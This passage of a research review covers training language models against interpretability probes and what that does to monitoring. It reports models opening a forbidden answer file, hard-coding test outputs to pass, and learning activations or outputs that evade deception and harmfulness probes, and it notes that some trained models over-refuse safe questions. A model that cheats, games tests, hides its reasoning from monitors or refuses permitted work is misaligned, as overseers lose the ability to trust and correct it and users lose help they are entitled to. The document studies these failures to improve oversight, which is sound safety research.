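The new encoding also shares a direction with the features that the model is supposed to use. In the example, the first unit encodes both the bird and the background, so a later projection that removes the background from it also removes some of the information about the bird. Something similar happened in the bird classifiers when the researchers refitted LEACE at every step. The cosine between the background's direction and the direction that separates the two types of bird (0 if perpendicular, 1 if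 identical) rose from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50 and from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2.

Such overlap does not always occur. In the sycophancy experiment, the original direction and the new part of the updated direction each had a cosine similarity below 0.1 with the direction that separates preferred from rejected replies.

Most large networks are residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. Fel and colleagues show that in these networks, every layer before the projection receives the same signal to restore the concept. Only the output weights of the last of these layers keep their old component along the deleted direction. In a language model, attention could also bring in the concept from another position in the text.

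Stopping training early can preserve some of the benefit if the concept is strongly correlated with the intended features. The model first makes up for the missing concept partly by relying more on those features, and later shifts that weight back to the concept. In a simplified version of the linear model with a correlation of 0.95, stopping at the best moment leaves the model with 53% of its original reliance on the concept and 2% of the extra loss that the projection caused. If the concept is independent of the intended features, the model has regained 86% of its original reliance by the time it recovers to the same loss.

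### Refitting the projection

If a concept comes back along a new direction, a developer can refit the projection to remove the concept again. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with six intended inputs, one unwanted input, and one nonlinear block on each side of the projection. They varied the number of steps between refits and trained new probes to predict the unwanted input from the projected activations. R² is the share of the unwanted input's variance that a probe predicts.

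| Time between refits | R² of a linear probe | R² of a nonlinear probe | Accuracy just after a new erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | 0.90 to 0.93 | not needed to detect it | about 0.50 |
| 10 steps or fewer | at most 0.014 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The best possible accuracy on this task was 0.806, and the best without the unwanted input was 0.652. With slow refits, the network had time to build a new linear encoding. The next erasure removed that encoding along with some of the intended features, so accuracy fell below 0.652.

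With frequent refits, the network moved the concept into a nonlinear encoding. A linear probe then detected almost no trace of the concept, although the network used it about as much as before. Another linear erasure hardly affected accuracy because it could not remove the nonlinear encoding.

These results come from a single random seed, and the boundary between 10 and 20 steps is not reliable. In a similar experiment with five seeds and refits every 20 steps, the network first rebuilt a linear encoding each time, but after 600 to 800 steps it had switched to a nonlinear one in every run. A longer run may therefore produce a nonlinear encoding where a shorter run does not.

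The nonlinear encoding grows more slowly because the layers before the projection have to strengthen it and the layers after the projection have to learn to decode it. Neither change lowers the loss much without the other. When the researchers removed the nonlinear block after the projection, the network could not use the encoding, and accuracy fell to about 0.50. A nonlinear probe could still decode the concept in that network, so a successful probe does not show that the rest of the network can use the information it decodes.

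It is uncertain how often this happens in larger models. The ninth block of DINOv2 had a similar second-order encoding under LEACE. But Fel and colleagues trained two language models against a probe that they refitted after every update, and found little sign of a nonlinear encoding.

The researchers deleted the direction along which the activations vary with the unwanted input, which corresponds to a difference of means. When they instead deleted the direction used by a linear probe, a new probe could still predict the input perfectly and the network's accuracy did not change. This deletion had not removed the information about the input, so the network did not have to compensate for its loss.

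### Five levels of monitoring

Whether someone can still monitor a concept after training depends on how much of the original monitor they may replace. Fel and colleagues define five levels, each allowing more changes than the one before:

| Level | Monitor | What it can detect that the previous level may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, unchanged | – |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | A concept that has moved to a new direction |
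| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | A concept that remains only in second-order statistics |
| 4 | A probe at another layer of the same model | A concept that a later layer has made linear again, or that an earlier layer still encodes |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | Signs of the concept that the trained model may not encode at all |

Checking which probes still detect the concept helps to identify what changed. If the original probe fails but a new linear probe works, the concept has moved to a different direction. If only a nonlinear probe works, the concept is no longer encoded linearly. If all three fail at the last layer, the readout probably can no longer use the concept. Failure at an earlier layer is less conclusive, because later layers might recover information that the probes missed.

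A separate model may still detect the water in a photograph after the bird classifier has stopped encoding it. That detection can help monitor the inputs, but it provides no information about the classifier's own representation.

All five levels describe what a monitor can detect, not what the network relies on. After training with the plain gradient penalty, the original probe could still detect the background almost perfectly, although the classifier had largely stopped relying on it. A developer would want this result, but the same probe also works well on a classifier that relies entirely on the background. In the made-up network at the start of this section, a monitor would find the background at level 1, and the relevance score would still be misleading.

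Other changes are possible besides the three seen in the bird classifier. Fel and colleagues point out that a network could encode a concept in interactions among more than two variables, or spread it across layers or positions in a text. For instance, suppose a concept is the product of three independent coordinates, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. A probe that uses only second-order statistics would miss it, because neither the averages nor any pair of coordinates reveals it.

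### Countermeasures and their limits

Recomputing the penalised direction during training works only if it happens often enough to follow changes in the encoder. Fel and colleagues compared refreshes every 50, 500 and 5,000 steps in the bird classifier, using gradient × input and ten random seeds. With refreshes every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there. With longer intervals, the score along the background's current direction could grow back between refreshes, and each refresh caused a larger temporary drop in accuracy.

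No single refresh interval suits every model, because the concept returns faster when the learning rate is higher or when ignoring the concept hurts task performance more. Each refresh removes the encoding that the model has just rebuilt, which creates a new error and restarts the process.

Refreshing very often is risky too, because frequent refits produced the nonlinear encoding in the small network. However, that network used a projection, and the relevance penalties did not have this effect in the bird classifier. With gradient × input, frequent refreshes can also make erasing the concept the easiest way to lower the penalty. A stop-gradient prevents this erasure, but the concept can still move.

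A developer can also check the model with a score that training did not use. In the bird experiment, the researchers recomputed the background's direction at every step for evaluation, even when the penalty used an outdated direction. The score along the current direction showed a dependence that the penalty could miss.

Checking the model with a different formula along the same direction may add nothing, because an affine readout that satisfies the gradient penalty also satisfies the deletion and shuffle scores. The check is more useful if it also uses an updated direction, new examples or a real change to the input. It becomes weaker if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes.

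A behavioural test measures reliance more directly by changing the concept and observing the output. The bird test set does this by showing every bird on both backgrounds. A classifier that has moved its background signal to another direction would still make more mistakes when the background changes, regardless of its score.

The small residual network allowed another kind of test, comparing accuracy just after a new erasure with the best accuracy possible without the concept. The network's accuracy was 0.80, but the intended inputs alone could give at most 0.652, so the network was still using the unwanted input. The researchers knew this limit because they had designed the data. For most real tasks, a developer would have to estimate it, for example by training a model on data with the concept removed.

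Behavioural tests also cover only the situations someone thought to include. Suppose a wolf classifier ignores snow in daylight but relies on it in dark photographs. If every test photograph of a wolf on grass was taken at noon, the classifier passes. Sycophancy is even harder to test for, because a test in which users dispute answers to multiple-choice questions may not reveal whether the model also praises a bad business plan.

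## Whether the score can still be trusted after training on it

Behavioural tests can miss sycophancy, so a developer may also want to look for it in the model's activations, using the same concept direction used in training. A low score could then mean that the model has become less sycophantic, or only that the direction no longer detects sycophancy. Which is more likely depends partly on how the score was used in training.

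Most experiments on this question use a simpler score than the relevance penalties do. In these experiments, a probe reads the activations for a piece of text, and training penalises high readings. Fel and colleagues say that such a penalty constrains what a model expresses, not what it relies on. For example, a chatbot must rely on recognising a harmful request to refuse it, but its answer should not express harmful content.

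### Two ways to lower the same score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a text, receives a reward for it, and becomes more likely to write texts that earn high rewards. Let π_θ(τ) be the probability that a model with parameters θ writes the text τ, and let c_θ(τ) be the probe's reading on that text. The expected reading is

J = Σ_τ π_θ(τ)·c_θ(τ).

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

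∇J = Σ_τ c_θ(τ)·∇π_θ(τ) + Σ_τ π_θ(τ)·∇c_θ(τ)

Following the first term makes texts with high readings less likely. Following the second changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower reading. Training uses both terms if the score is attached, but only the first if it is detached, because a detached score is treated as a fixed number.

Suppose a model cheats on half of its attempts. Cheating earns 1 more than honest work, but the probe reads 2 on cheating and 0 on honest work, and training subtracts the reading from the reward. With a detached score, cheating earns a net 1 less than honest work, and training eliminates it. With an attached score, training also lowers the reading. If one parameter controls how often the model cheats, another controls the reading on cheating, and training takes very small steps, cheating first falls to about 43%. By then the reading has dropped to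 1, which only cancels the extra reward. The reading keeps falling, so cheating rises towards 100%. This is an extreme case, because the second parameter affects nothing except the reading.

Even when the score is detached, so that no gradient flows through it, training can change the score a text receives. The probe is applied to the activations of the model being trained, and every update can change those activations as a side effect. A developer can prevent this by keeping a copy of a model with fixed parameters, running each new text through the copy, and applying the probe to the copy's activations instead. The same text then always gets the same score.

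| Score | What its gradient changes directly | Can the reading of a fixed text change? |
|---|---|---|
| Attached | The texts and their activations | Yes, directly |
| Detached, current model | Only the texts | Yes, as a side effect |
| Frozen copy, used as a reward | Only the texts | No |

A frozen copy can still score some texts wrongly, and training can favour those texts. It also can't measure what the current model relies on, because its parameters are old. The relevance penalties in earlier sections were therefore attached. Their training examples were fixed, so the first term was zero and only the second remained.

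### A forbidden file

Fel and colleagues compared the three options on a number game called Countdown. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads numbers from a file and must combine them into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. A second file contains the target itself, but the instructions forbid the model to open it. The model can succeed without breaking this rule because the target is always the lowest number in the range. A correct answer earns 1 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second, and failure earns nothing.

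For each run, the researchers took the highest reading in the text and compared it with the readings of 31 other runs on the same problem. A run one standard deviation above the group's average lost up to 0.4 of its reward. The penalty shrank when all the runs earned similar rewards, so it had to work before every run was cheating.

Without the penalty, the share of runs that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty along a random direction made no difference. Discarding the runs that cheated worked in only one of three attempts. Every variant that used the real score nearly eliminated cheating within about ten updates, and honest solutions rose to 96–98%.

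The researchers then checked whether the original probe still worked by running texts from the untrained model through the trained ones. The probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance, after 150 updates with an attached score. With the other variants, it fell only to between 0.87 and 0.90. A newly fitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

The attached score had therefore both stopped the cheating and ruined the original probe. In the made-up example, cheating returned once the reading fell, because it always earned more reward than not cheating. In Countdown, the permitted method could also earn the full reward, so returning to the forbidden file offered the model nothing extra.

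The behaviour carried over to a chess task that the models had not trained on, which also included a forbidden file with the answer. The untrained model opened this file in 30% of puzzles, and the model trained on Countdown without a penalty opened it in 99%. Models trained with the score opened it in at most 0.4%. They solved 48% to 60% of the puzzles honestly when the score came from their own activations and 71% when it came from a frozen model. But the frozen model was a different, larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, so the experiment does not show whether freezing caused the improvement.

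### Harmful answers

The number game still had a task reward that favoured correct answers. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, tried a harder case in which the probe supplies the only signal about what the model should do. They trained two language models that answered harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. The score was attached, and a second loss kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the originals.

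With a fixed probe, the loss on the probe fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updating the probe after every training step worked much better. Each update ran the same labelled texts through the current model. A similar method raised the honesty of a third model, Qwen3-14B, from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 on a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs.

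New linear probes worked almost as well on the trained models as on the originals, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. Libon and colleagues take this as evidence that training on a probe does not necessarily prevent later monitoring. However, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the trained models' answers to harmful requests, and a large share was disrupted text. A probe's score can be used to penalise harmful content, but it does not define a good answer.

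Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment and also tested the original probe. They compared the attached score with a reward based on a difference-of-means direction, which they read either from the current model or from a frozen copy of the original. They chose one version of each trained model by its harmfulness on a separate set of prompts, provided that it kept at least 95% of its general ability and answered at least 80% of one set of safe questions. The results below come from prompts that played no part in that choice, with Mistral first and Llama second:

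| Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe questions answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73, 0.72 | 91%, 89% | 0.87, 0.87 |
| DPO with preferences from a judge of the text | 0.38, 0.52 | 91%, 90% | 0.86, 0.87 |
| Attached probe, updated | 0.21, 0.30 | 91%, 86% | 0.64, 0.52 |
| Reward from the current model | 0.01, 0.02 | 72%, 73% | 0.84, 0.85 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01, 0.03 | 67%, 81% | 0.84, 0.85 |

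The rewards almost eliminated harmful answers and preserved the original probe, but they also left many safe questions unanswered. Models trained with the frozen copy refused 14% to 20% of the safe questions used in choosing the models, and the Mistral model failed to answer a third of the other safe questions.

The table alone cannot establish that attaching the score damaged the probe, because the attached runs used a probe and the reward runs used a difference of means. Two further comparisons separate the effect of attachment from that of the score type. With the probe as a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. Adding an attached probe loss to a method that read the text with a frozen copy lowered the AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each setting had only one random seed, but both comparisons agree with the Countdown result.

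With an attached score, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the researchers updated the probe used in training. New linear probes still reached 0.84 to 0.86. Updating the probe during training may improve the model's behaviour, as Libon and colleagues found, but it did not prevent the drop in AUROC for the probe set aside at the start.

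After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, which is worse than guessing. It now tended to rate harmful answers as less harmful than safe ones. New linear probes still reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers, and nonlinear probes improved on them by at most 0.04. The concept had therefore not moved into the kind of nonlinear code that appeared in the small residual network.

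Although the score came from layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient passes back through all the earlier layers. A spare probe at another layer would therefore not have helped much.

Only testing the probe on labelled examples shows whether it still works. Measuring how far the concept direction has turned is unreliable. The difference of means turned by up to 62° on Mistral with an attached score, but it also turned by about 50° with the frozen copy, where the original probe still worked. A probe's direction and the difference of means can differ, as the brightness example showed.

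Longer training also exposed a weakness of the frozen copy. The model learned to answer with long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which received low harmfulness readings but were not useful.

### Cheating that the detector misses

Harmful answers earned nothing extra in these experiments. The pressure to deceive is stronger when a task pays for it. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, studied a coding task in which a model can pass the tests by writing the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem. A probe for deception supplied the penalty. They distinguish three outcomes:

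- The model stays honest.
- The model deceives, and its activations have changed so that the probe no longer detects it. They call this obfuscated activations.
- The model deceives with text that the probe fails to flag, which they call an obfuscated policy.

The two kinds of deception correspond roughly to the two terms of the gradient. Ordinary reinforcement learning never differentiates the reward, so a penalty in the reward pushes the model towards different texts but not directly towards different activations. Taufeeque and colleagues argue for this theoretically and report that the penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies. The activations drifted away from what the probe could detect, but this happened with or without the penalty.

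Because of that drift, training on the task may make a probe work less well even without the penalty, so other experiments need a comparison model trained without it. The harmfulness experiment included one, and the original probe stayed at 0.87 on that model.

The evidence on detached penalties is mixed. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough for a model to learn representations that evade a probe. Detaching the score prevents the model from learning this directly through the probe's gradients, but the probe may still become unreliable.

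In the coding task, training could produce an honest model when the detector penalty and the KL penalty, which keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original model, were both high enough. A small example shows why raising only one may not be enough. Suppose the original model is honest 90% of the time, cheats detectably 9% of the time and cheats undetectably 1% of the time. Cheating earns 1 more than honesty, minus the detector penalty if the probe catches it. If β is the weight of the KL penalty, the best policy's probabilities are the original ones multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled to add up to 1.

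| KL weight β | Detector penalty | Honest | Detected cheating | Undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.04% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.4% | 0% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 1 | 3 | 96% | 1% | 3% |

If the KL penalty is weak, the detector penalty replaces detected cheating with undetected cheating. A strong KL penalty keeps undetected cheating rare by holding the model close to its original behavior. This works only if the original model is mostly honest, and it can also limit what the model learns from the task.

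### Choosing training examples with a probe

A probe can also affect training by selecting the training data, without being part of the loss or the reward. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, to write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe selected the least and most toxic reply to each comment, and DPO trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. For comparison, they also selected replies with a classifier that reads only the text.

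The AUROC figures are for probes not used in training. The researchers fitted the held-out probes before training and the new ones afterwards.

| Replies chosen by | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of the replies were toxic. Training with the text classifier reduced toxicity the most but left it harder to detect in the activations, even though that training used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preferences based on a probe reward the model for keeping the features that the probe reads. The results are noisy and come from one random seed, so this explanation is tentative. Still, they show that avoiding interpretability tools during training doesn't guarantee that those tools will keep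 working.

The same researchers also tried an attached penalty while training the model to imitate toxic comments. Ordinary training raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and training with the penalty still raised it to 35%. The probes used in the penalty had an AUROC of 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training. New probes reached 0.957 to 0.973. AUROC fell much less than in the harmfulness experiment, but the model's behaviour also changed much less.

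### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training an AI with interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique". He argued that such training destroys the techniques' value for finding out what the AI is doing. Longterm Wiki's *Zvi Mowshowitz* traces the argument to an OpenAI paper about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. That paper found that penalising bad reasoning could lead a model to hide it while continuing the bad behaviour.

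Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2022. He warned that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned ones that are harder to detect. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes this warning and agrees that the practice deserves its bad reputation, but defends it under particular conditions.

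A related argument is that researchers should keep tools for reading a model's internals out of training for the same reason they hold out test data, which is to check whether the model has learned more than the training examples. For example, suppose 10% of Countdown runs open the forbidden file, and the probe is equally accurate on runs that open it and runs that don't. At the probe's original accuracy of 98%, a clean reading lowers the chance that the run cheated from 10% to 0.2%. At 57%, it lowers that chance only to about 8%.

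Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that researching the use of model internals in training is reasonable. Libon and colleagues agree with him that more evidence is needed on both the benefits of this training and its risks to interpretability tools. One argument for the research is that every training method optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour. Training on outputs can also teach a model to look good without being good, so whether training on internals is worse is an empirical question. There are also many interpretability tools, and training that breaks one probe may leave others intact.

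Tom McGrath of Goodfire proposes a more ambitious approach, which he calls intentional design, in which developers would see what a model would learn from a piece of data and change that lesson during training. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's first proof of concept was a probe for hallucinations that was used to steer the model while it was running and to supply rewards for further training. Critics reply that selecting among the parts of a model that researchers understand shifts optimization pressure onto the parts they don't.

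Others think the risk depends on what kind of feature the score captures. If the probe detects a by-product of cheating, training can change the by-product with little effect on performance, like the second parameter in the made-up example. If it detects something the model needs to perform the task at all, hiding that feature would also make the model perform worse. It is hard to know beforehand which kind of feature a probe has found. High accuracy on the original model is not enough to tell, since the harmfulness probe started at 0.87 in every run.

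These positions conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different methods. A ban on all training with interpretability tools covers attached scores, detached scores and frozen copies. The experiments give much stronger reasons to avoid attached scores than the other two if the original probe has to remain useful. Both sides can also cite the effect of longer training. The linear code for harmfulness survived 400 updates, but training a frontier model involves far more optimisation, and the small residual network eventually developed a nonlinear code.

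They disagree more directly about refitting probes during training. Libon and colleagues had to refit theirs to change their models' behaviour. The objection is that repeated refitting pushes the model towards representing the concept in a way that no probe of that kind can read, whereas a new probe may still be able to read it after training against one fixed probe. In the harmfulness experiment, new linear probes worked equally well after both kinds of training, but the training lasted only 50 updates.

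The most important difference may be whether an independent check exists. In Countdown, a log records whether the model opened the file, and people can recognise a harmful answer by reading it. Researchers can therefore fit a new probe and test it against these labels. A developer who fears that a model is hiding its aims has no such labels. Examples of a model lying on instruction can help, but a probe that detects those lies may miss others. The held-out test argument is strongest here, where the probe might be the only evidence.

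Research and deployment also carry different risks. An experiment on a small open model can reveal which methods break a probe without endangering anyone who relies on it. Some critics worry that companies will adopt a method because it suppresses reward hacking, before anyone has shown that monitoring still works. Fel and colleagues respond that current training already creates similar pressure, for example when developers adjust rewards after a monitor reveals a problem. They leave open whether their mostly favourable monitoring results will hold for frontier models.
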